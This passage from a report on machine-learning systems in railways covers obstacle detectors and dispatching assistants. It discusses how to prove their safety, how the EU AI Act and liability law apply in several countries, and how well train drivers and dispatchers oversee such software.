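where *h* is the number of obstacles the train meets per hour and *m* is the share that the detector misses. Suppose a train meets one obstacle in 1,000 hours and the detector misses 1 percent of them. Then *r* is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 100 times the less strict target. To meet that target, the detector could miss only one obstacle in 10,000.

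Proving such a low rate by running trains is even harder. If a detector makes no dangerous error in *T* hours, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. For a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, *T* is 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 12 hours a day, would need almost seven years without a dangerous error. If the supplier retrained the detector during that time, the count would strictly have to start again.

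Rule-based software would also need impractically long tests, but engineers can justify it another way. The regulation requires them to control systematic faults by following recognised safety and quality processes. They can write down what the program must do, review the code against that, and check that their tests have run every part of the code. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that this last check, called code coverage, does not work for learned software. A neural network runs much the same code on every image, and its errors come from the numbers it learned, so testers could run all the code on one picture of an empty track and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a child.

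### Would two detectors, or a detector and a driver, be enough?

Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that a single learned detector cannot meet a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but that a combination could. They analysed a design for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. In each module, a neural network and a conventional image-processing program examine the track separately. If either detects an obstacle, the module reports one. Three such modules feed another voting device.

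The paper finds that, under its assumptions, the design meets the target with cameras alone, and it describes the design as certifiable today. This result comes from mathematical models, not from trains in service. It also relies on the lower target, which the paper justifies by arguing that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

The main dispute is over whether the two programs' errors are independent. If each program misses one obstacle in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. But if fog hides one obstacle in 1,000 from both programs, the pair will miss more than ten times as many. Gleirscher and colleagues sensibly propose a statistical test for independence, but its result would depend on whether the test images contained enough fog. Extra channels that can each stop the train would probably also cause more false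 alarms.

A driver might serve as the second channel. The regulation allows a less demanding design target if the proposer can demonstrate that a safeguard outside the technical system, which can be operational, keeps the railway equally safe. If the driver catches nine out of ten obstacles that the detector misses, the detector could fail ten times as often for the same risk. The driver would have to catch 99 percent of the misses if the detector fails 100 times as often as the target allows.

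No experiment described so far supports a figure like that for drivers who have become used to a learned detector. Fog is again a problem because it would hide the same person from both the driver and the camera. A railway that relied on the driver without such evidence would be assuming something the regulation requires it to demonstrate.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest other ways to make learned software easier to approve. One is to define the conditions in which it may operate, such as a minimum visibility, and detect when the train leaves them. This would help with fog, but the train would then need to slow down or hand over to a person. Another is a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image cannot change the answer:

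*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) whenever ‖*δ*‖ < *c*,

where *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) is the detector's answer, *δ* is the change and *c* is the largest change that the guarantee covers. This protects against slight distortions, but the answer may have been wrong to begin with, and heavy fog changes an image by far more than a small *c*.

They also warn that the usual tools for explaining a neural network's output give only a representation of its reasoning. For now, they think the only safe way to get trustworthy explanations is to use a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a decision tree. Such a model may suit maintenance forecasting but is unlikely to recognise people in camera images well enough.

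### The AI Act's indirect route to rail

The EU AI Act imposes strict requirements on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, including the changes that Regulation 2026/1744 made in July.

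Rail's main technical law, Directive 2016/797, is listed in Section B of Annex I to the EU AI Act. Article 2 exempts products in that section from most of the Act, including the direct duties on makers and users. Instead, Article 106 requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain future rail rules about AI safety components.

"Take into account" is weaker than "apply". Under a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 106 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2016/797*, the Commission should also respect each sector's technical features and not interfere with its existing approval and enforcement bodies. Train companies would therefore probably keep dealing with the railway authorities they know. Ireland's rail regulator, for instance, is preparing for possible extra responsibilities for AI on railways, according to CRR's *Artificial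 Intelligence*.

The other route to high-risk status, Annex III, covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not mention rail. The Act's full requirements can therefore apply to software that adjusts traffic lights but not to software for detecting people on a railway line. One possible defence is that railways already had a demanding approval system, though it was not designed for machine learning.

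### A dispatching assistant and an obstacle detector

Neither the Act nor the available guidance classifies these two railway tools by name, so the following is an inference from the texts.

The Act defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The July changes exclude AI used only for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance or assisting users, but include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A recital to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provider's intended purpose determines whether a system has a safety function. The rule on dangerous failures applies even if the provider describes the system as an optimiser.

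A dispatching assistant such as ADA-PMB probably isn't a safety component, because its purpose is to reduce delays and, in normal operation, the interlocking prevents its mistakes from causing a collision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, support this reading. They exclude tools that merely inform or optimise, such as road-traffic software that analyses flows without directly triggering changes that may affect safety. However, this example concerns Annex III, and the final wording could differ.

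Under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. A dispatcher's approval of each recommendation would therefore not exempt the dispatching assistant. The better argument against classifying it as high-risk is that other equipment stops its errors from hurting anyone, and the guidelines do take such backup systems into account.

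That argument does not hold during degraded working, when this equipment may be out of action. A cautious provider could exclude degraded working from the intended use and make the software stop giving advice when the protection fails.

A learned obstacle detector is almost certainly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent collisions. This is clearest on a driverless train. It is probably also true at GoA2, where the detector only warns the driver, because the exception for user assistance covers only aspects unrelated to safety. But this classification would have little immediate effect. The detector's maker would still have to satisfy railway law, and the AI Act's requirements would apply to the detector only through future rail rules.

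### What the Act would require of human oversight

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
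- stop it in a safe state

If a future rail rule adopted these requirements, a railway would find it hard to defend the Dutch test system that gave remote drivers about one second to correct a misread signal. The clause on automation bias is weaker because a maker might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual. None of the railway experiments described so far tested whether such a warning makes people check more carefully.

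Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Before introducing it at work, they must inform the affected staff and their representatives. These duties would be important to a dispatcher whose manager disliked staff rejecting the system's recommendations, because authority to overrule the system is of little use to dispatchers if using it damages their careers.

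However, Article 106 refers only to the section of the Act that contains Article 14. Article 26 is in the next section, so the Commission does not have to consider it when writing rail rules. The same gap affects accident evidence. The requirement to design systems that record logs is in the same section as Article 14, but the duty to keep those logs for at least six months is in the next one. A rail rule could therefore take account of everything Article 106 mentions and still leave investigators without the detector's records. The Commission could close this gap, and existing railway safety duties may partly cover it.

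Software that monitors the driver might come under the Act more directly than software that monitors the track. Annex III lists emotion recognition and AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. The draft guidelines do not count detecting a tired driver as emotion recognition. But if a train company also used the data to evaluate its drivers' performance, Articles 14 and 26 could apply in full.

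Article 106 has applied since 27 July 2026, but it has little practical effect until the Commission writes new rail rules. The high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The law firm Cooley notes that the original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, and attributes the Annex III delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if they are already on the market.

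### Who pays the victims?

The railway safety directive and the risk-assessment regulation both leave civil liability to national law. A company could therefore follow every approval rule and still have to compensate someone its train injured.

Victims may also be able to claim from the maker of the software. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A detector that misses one person is not automatically defective, since no detector is perfect, and the maker's claims about it would matter.

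Two of the directive's provisions should help people harmed by learned software. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. Without these provisions, a passenger would have little chance of proving why a neural network failed to detect a tree.

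The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift blame to the driver. If a defective detector and a driver's late braking together injure a passenger, the driver's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to that passenger. The manufacturer may still try to recover part of the compensation from the train company under national law. An injured driver is in a weaker position, because a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

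The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to sue the makers and users of AI for negligence, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims who want to hold a train company liable for misusing a detector therefore have to rely on each country's rules.

In Germany, the Liability Act (*Haftpflichtgesetz*) already requires a railway operator to pay for deaths and injuries caused by running the railway, even if nobody made a mistake. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that the railway could not have prevented. A software error would hardly qualify, because it comes from inside the railway's own operation. The Act caps this liability at a lump sum of 600,000 euros per person, and victims who want more have to prove fault or use another law.

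A passenger injured in Germany would therefore not have to prove whether the dispatcher, the driver or the detector failed. The companies could argue about that afterwards. Strict liability removes one reason to blame the person nearest the accident, but it does not protect a driver from prosecution or losing their licence.

### Britain, the United States and Japan

British law also puts most of the duty on companies. Train and track operators generally need a safety certificate or authorisation, and the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect staff and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. It also requires employees to take reasonable care, so a driver who ignored the track while automatic train operation (ATO) was running could in principle commit an offence. Injured passengers usually have to prove negligence or a defective product.

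No general British law requires a driver on every train. London's Docklands Light Railway has used rule-based automation since 1987, normally with a member of staff on board but no driver in a cab. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car from prosecution for many offences while an authorised system is driving, but train drivers who supervise ATO have no equivalent protection.

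The United States has been stricter about staffing. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule that generally requires at least two crew members on a train, with exceptions for some one-person operations. The rule does not cover metros such as Washington's. Injured railway workers can sue their employer under the Federal Employers' Liability Act if the employer's negligence contributed to the injury. Their own negligence reduces their compensation but does not rule it out. Passengers mostly rely on state law and can sue both the railway and its suppliers, as the victims did after Fort Totten.

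Japan has created a job between driver and attendant. On JR Kyushu's Kashii Line, rule-based ATO has driven passenger trains since March 2024 with a staff member in the front cab who does not need a driver's licence. That person watches the track and can make an emergency stop, but may not be able to drive the train onwards. Japanese railways call this arrangement GoA2.5.

Japanese companies can owe compensation for their employees' mistakes, but only individuals can be convicted of causing death by professional negligence. In 2005 a manually driven train took a curve too fast at Amagasaki, killing 106 passengers and the driver. Courts later acquitted four former presidents of the operator, JR West, who were tried over the failure to install equipment that would have slowed the train.

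## What makes oversight effective, and how could a railway prove it?

Article 14 of the AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no test of whether they can do it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose that oversight is effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe, which a railway could measure. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. A person can take over when the system fails, detect and override its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone.

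A railway may achieve one of these and fail at another. A remote operator who brings a stopped train to the next station has taken over successfully, even if nobody could have spotted the error that stopped it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The Dutch remote drivers who had about one second to correct a misread signal were nearly in that position.

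### Showing what the software intends to do

People who can see the software's plan can compare it with their own and object before it acts. A line on the GoA2 display showing the next speed change could let a driver do this, and might also prevent needless interventions. Dressler and colleagues report that in tests of ATO at a Dutch train operator, drivers seemed to intervene because they lacked information about what the system was doing.

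The most detailed experiment on showing a system's reasoning comes from outside railways. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles for each one. A program advised them, and the researchers had set its advice to be right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, the display showed how the program had reached its advice and the outcome it predicted. On those missions, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier.

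Earlier experiments with similar tasks give a railway more reason to be cautious about explanations. In two of them, people who saw the reasoning behind the advice became more inclined to agree with it, and most of the improvement came from accepting good advice rather than rejecting bad advice. In another, people who saw the reasoning caught fewer errors than people who saw less. A dispatcher might likewise be persuaded by a well-explained recommendation and stop looking for what it leaves out.

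Evidence from professionals is also mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports two simulator experiments in which licensed nuclear plant crews seemed to benefit from seeing what the automation of individual components was doing. But Rajabiyazdi, in a meta-analysis of ten studies, could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

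Confidence ratings are a popular addition to AI advice. In *Making sure artificial intelligence works in harmony with people*, Leach, head of human factors at Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), imagines digital assistants that offer railway staff several options, each with a rating. In the vehicle experiment, however, labelling advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident brought no overall benefit. When confidence was low, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice.

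There is less to show with a learned obstacle detector. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model generally behaves, from local ones, which give the reasons for a single output. Global explanations could help in driver training, and railways already use local ones when investigating incidents. At 160 km/h, a train travels 89 metres in the two seconds a driver might spend on a local explanation.

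*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the detector, especially to help people understand false alarms. But if the detector misses someone, the driver gets no alert and has no reason to look at the highlighted image. It might help more to display the detector's current range, so that a driver who enters fog knows it has shrunk to 150 metres.

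### Questions to keep the driver alert

Another remedy is to give the driver more to do. One theory behind this is that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little, so a driver with an easy job has less attention available when something goes wrong.

Robinson, Waters and colleagues (2015), in *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, studied ten drivers on a British operator's training simulator. Each driver made two undemanding runs, and during one an experimenter asked questions about the driving task at fixed intervals. The questions made drivers feel more alert, delayed the onset of sleepiness and increased the effort they reported. But they made no detectable difference to how well the drivers drove, including how they controlled their speed and responded to track workers and a failed level crossing.

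Robinson and colleagues suggest that motivated drivers may have made up for the boredom by trying harder, and that they may not have known the route well enough for familiarity to cause lapses. The training simulator also recorded reaction times only coarsely. With ten people, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from the questions.

The measures included speeding and variation in speed, so the drivers were apparently controlling the train themselves. Questions might help a GoA2 driver more, because that driver has less to do, but they might also distract the driver from looking out of the window. If a remedy makes drivers feel more alert but there is no evidence that they perform better, a railway should be wary of it, because drivers may then trust themselves to notice things they still miss.

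### Sensors that detect low vigilance

Sensors might reveal when a driver needs a break. Bosch and colleagues had 14 drivers supervise three fully automated simulator runs. During the second, the drivers also did a demanding 55-minute memory task designed to tire them. The researchers then compared the third run with the first on eight measures.

Only the change in heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, was statistically significant. Drivers also blinked for longer, felt sleepier and missed more reminders from the dead man's handle, a device they must operate regularly to show that they are responsive. These differences were large, but the group was so small that they could have arisen by chance.

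The heart rate variability result is hard to use because the paper contradicts itself. It predicts that mental fatigue will raise variability, then reports that variability fell and that every measure changed in the expected direction. Anyone designing an alarm would need to know whether a rise or a fall indicates fatigue. Bosch and colleagues repeated the experiment with six drivers on real trains, which may help settle the question.

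A difference between group averages also doesn't show how well a sensor would classify one driver at one moment. Suppose drivers are dangerously inattentive 2 percent of the time, and a sensor check detects 80 percent of those moments but wrongly reports 5 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 checks, the sensor would give 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. About three in four alarms would go to drivers who were paying attention, and many drivers would soon learn to ignore them.

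### Driving by hand and practising with failures

Regular manual driving should preserve skill and break up long spells of monitoring. Dressler and colleagues report that a Dutch operator's simulator study raised the possibility of limiting ATO to set periods. They mention that boredom may need a remedy after 10 minutes. A train at 140 km/h covers only about 23 kilometres in that time, so a strict 10-minute limit would remove much of ATO's benefit on long-distance trains.

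A driver who switched between manual and automatic driving every 10 minutes would change modes 11 times in two hours, and might occasionally forget which mode the train was in. Driving whole journeys by hand on certain days might be safer, though railways don't know how many days drivers need to keep the skill. None of the railway studies described so far compared drivers who regularly drove by hand with drivers who didn't.

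Manual practice alone also does not fully prepare drivers to supervise automation. Someone who drives well may still fail to notice that the software has stopped braking. Dressler and colleagues point out that drivers trained for GoA2 may also lose their skill with the automation if few of their trains have it.

Simulator training with planted failures gives drivers direct practice in supervising automation. An instructor makes the automatic train operation (ATO) system ignore a speed restriction, or makes a detector miss a person, without telling the driver when. The driver learns what a failure looks like and has a reason to keep expecting one. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

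The best material for training drivers to catch a learned detector's failures would be recordings of objects it really missed, because failures that an instructor invents may be much easier to spot. The railway would have to replace the recordings after retraining the detector, since the new version may fail on different images. Railways have not yet established whether such practice works or how long its effect lasts. Existing experiments planted failures to measure people's performance rather than to train them, and a driver who expects trouble in the simulator may relax again in the cab.

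Dispatchers could practise spotting a bad AI recommendation mixed into a simulated shift. Inserting one during live operations would be riskier, because the software would have to withdraw it before the signaller acted on it.

### Seven principles and nine levels

RSSB has tried to turn research of this kind into general guidance for railways. Leach, McCulloch and Arnes (2025), in *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence*, set out seven principles:

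| Principle | What it asks of a railway |
|---|---|
| User empowerment | Divide the work so that AI supports people's strengths and makes up for their limitations |
| Ongoing capability development | Keep people competent as the AI changes |
| Collaborative human-AI teamwork | Treat the AI as an active member of the team |
| Transparency and explainability | Let users understand the AI well enough to step in |
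| Calibrated trust | Help users rely on the AI neither too much nor too little |
| Ethical awareness | Respect social norms and look for bias |
| Proactive organisational readiness | Prepare staff and the organisation before the AI arrives |

Leach and colleagues reviewed 187 papers, mainly about cars, healthcare and aviation, where AI is more established than on Britain's railways. They then refined a draft of their principles through interviews with British and European experts in AI, rail or human factors. The principles are sensible, but they come from other industries and expert opinion. The team calls them an initial contribution that railways still need to evaluate in practice.

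*Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation* (Leach, 2026) includes an invented scenario that shows how they might apply. A machine-learning camera system on station platforms keeps flagging people in hoodies as high-risk. A safety officer reports the pattern, and an investigation finds that the system has associated hoodies with trespassing. Leach presents this as a success for explainability, but the officer noticed the problem before anyone explained the system's reasoning. She could also see the pattern because it consisted of false alarms, whereas trespassers whom the system missed would have produced no alarms for her to compare.

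Human readiness levels are more specific about when to test. Engineers already use technology readiness levels to describe how close an invention is to routine use. The human scale, which became an American standard in September 2021 according to Johns Hopkins APL (2022), does the same for how well people can use it. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, describe nine levels in three phases:

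- At levels 1 to 3, researchers study the users and write requirements based on what those people can do.
- At levels 4 to 6, users try prototypes, first on parts of the task and then in a realistic simulator or the real environment.
- At levels 7 to 9, representative users test the finished system in operation, and the organisation keeps monitoring how people perform with it.

Yalim and Handley propose that an AI system should pass both a technical check and a human check at every level. In their example, a learned model ranks maintenance jobs. To pass level 4, the model must meet its performance targets and maintenance staff must have tried an early prototype.

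Dressler and colleagues recommend using both scales when introducing ATO. The Dutch signal-reading system shows why. It ran on a real line, which suggests the technology was fairly advanced, but it would probably have failed level 6 because drivers couldn't make corrections in time. However, the level descriptions don't specify what share of errors people must catch, and Yalim and Handley list systems that keep learning after deployment as a challenge. A retrained detector might need to repeat several levels.

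### How much does the driver add to a detector?

To set a pass mark, a railway needs to know how many dangerous objects get past both the detector and the driver. If the detector misses a share *m* of objects, and the driver catches a share *c* of those in time, the share that gets past both is

*u* = *m*(1 − *c*).

Suppose the detector misses 1 object in 1,000 and the driver catches 90 percent of the misses. Out of 10,000 objects, the detector misses 10, the driver catches 9 of those, and 1 goes undetected.

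Suppose the detector's misses all happen in fog, where the driver catches only 30 percent of them. The detector still misses 10 objects in 10,000, but 7 now get through. If half the misses happen in fog and half in clear weather, the driver catches 60 percent overall and 4 get through.

Testing drivers on randomly chosen objects would not reveal this. Drivers might spot 99 percent of them, because most would be easy to see, yet do badly on the few that the detector misses. The test has to use objects that the detector misses, under the conditions in which it misses them. So *c* depends on both the driver and the detector, and a new version of the software could change it even if the driver's eyesight and attention stayed the same.

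### What would proof take?

To claim with 95 percent confidence that its drivers miss fewer than 1 in 100 detector failures, a railway would need to plant about 300 failures and have the drivers catch them all. If drivers missed 1 in 100, their chance of catching *n* failures in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches 299. If they missed one planted failure, the railway would need about 470 in total, and the drivers would have to catch all the others.

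Even good drivers could fail this test. If they missed 1 failure in 200, they would have only a 22 percent chance of catching all 300. A railway would therefore be wise to include more failures in the test and allow a few misses.

Existing studies are much smaller. In the first MIT experiment, participants faced about 27 equipment faults with the autopilot on. Spring and colleagues gave 40 students two signal failures each, or 80 in total, but only some of the students had an autopilot. The German experiment with cubes recorded 690 reactions, so researchers can gather enough data, but those drivers had no detector to rely on.

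Giving a few people many failures each is a poor shortcut. They would soon expect the next one, and results from the same person tend to resemble each other. Statisticians can estimate how much information such a test contains with

*N* = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of failures, *k* is the number per driver and *ρ* is the correlation between one driver's results. If 30 drivers face 10 failures each and the correlation is 0.1, the 300 failures provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Catching them all would support a claim of roughly 1 miss in 50.

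A railway with 300 drivers could instead plant one failure in each driver's annual simulator session and have its answer within a year. This is more practical than the 30 million hours of running needed to prove the detector's own failure rate. The result would cover only the conditions tested, so clear weather and fog would each need about 300 failures. It would also come from a simulator, where drivers know that someone is watching.

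A less ambitious claim needs fewer planted failures. Twenty-nine would be enough to show that drivers catch more than 90 percent, as the more favourable calculation above assumed, if the drivers caught every one. But drivers who catch 95 percent of failures would catch all 29 less than a quarter of the time.

### What override rates can and cannot show

Railways could collect override rates much more cheaply than they could plant failures. For a dispatcher, the override rate is the share of recommendations rejected. It mixes two very different kinds of decision:

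*o* = *wr* + (1 − *w*)*f*,

where *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *r* is the share of wrong ones that the dispatcher rejects and *f* is the share of good ones that the dispatcher rejects.

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a dispatcher who rejects exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5 percent. A dispatcher who accepts all 50 wrong recommendations and rejects 50 good ones has the same rate, despite catching no errors.

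An override in the cab may result more from the display than from the driver's judgement. The Dutch drivers who took control because they couldn't see what ATO was doing may have interrupted good braking. A better display could lower the override rate without making drivers less careful.

Managers can still use override rates to decide when to investigate. A dispatcher who never rejects the software's recommendations during a week when it had known bad data has probably stopped checking them. If the override rate falls steadily after the software is introduced, the software may have improved or staff may have grown complacent, and managers need to find out which.

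To test whether its oversight is effective, a railway could have experienced dispatchers judge a random sample of recommendations without knowing whether colleagues accepted them. The sample must include accepted recommendations, because those contain the errors that dispatchers missed. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of review systemic oversight, in which people look for problems across many decisions and change the system. The review can take days, so it could improve later recommendations but not correct a bad one in time.

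Setting a target for override rates would make them less reliable as evidence of effective oversight. Dispatchers who had to reject at least 5 percent of recommendations could meet the target by rejecting ones that made little difference.

### Should railways strengthen the human role or remove it?

A serious argument against these remedies is that they preserve a job people should not have. Leach lists long vigilance tasks among the things people do badly and AI might do for them. Supervising a detector is such a task, because the driver has to watch for rare failures for hours. The alternative is to make the machine safe enough that the railway does not have to rely on the driver to catch its failures.

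Dressler and colleagues cite incidents on GoA2 metros that support this view. In 2019, a train derailed on the Bucharest metro even though a driver was in the cab. Software limitations and the driver's inadequate intervention both contributed, and the driver had apparently trusted the automation too much.

Driverless metros are the best evidence that trains can carry passengers safely with nobody watching the track from a cab. Cities including Lille and Copenhagen have run them for decades, mostly with rule-based automation. Measuring whether they are safer than other metros would require comparing them with similar lines that have drivers.

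They provide much less evidence about learned detectors, because these metros mostly don't need them. Tunnels, fences, viaducts and platform doors keep people off the track, and there are no level crossings. If a train stops, staff can usually reach it fairly soon. An open railway may have hundreds of crossings and long stretches where people or cattle can walk onto the line. Removing the driver there means either building similar barriers or relying on a detector to spot people and animals on the track, which most driverless metros don't need their equipment to do.

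Even driverless metros keep people in control centres. A driver does more than look for obstacles. Dressler and colleagues cite research finding that unplanned events, such as equipment failures and blocked tracks, are common and often require human judgement. A railway that removed the driver would have to have someone else handle these events or accept longer delays.

Hunter and colleagues interviewed British railway professionals, who had little wish to remove drivers but welcomed technology that would help them, particularly with reading signs and signals. The researchers recruited the interviewees through the drivers' union, so other railway staff might disagree. The interviews also suggest that it would be hard to prove a machine safe when operating on its own, because railways have largely judged safety by looking back at accidents, which are too rare to provide much evidence about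 a new system before it enters service.

Keeping the driver can also make travel less safe. One interviewee pointed out that people who can't take a train may travel by car instead, which is more dangerous. If driverless operation allowed a railway to run more trains, people who switched from cars could be safer even if the trains became no safer.

In the earlier calculation, the detector has 10 misses in 10,000. To replace a driver who catches 90 percent of them, the railway needs a detector with 1 miss in 10,000. If the driver catches only 30 percent, a detector with 7 is enough. Weaker human oversight is therefore easier to replace, and a railway that hasn't measured *c* can't know how good a detector it needs.
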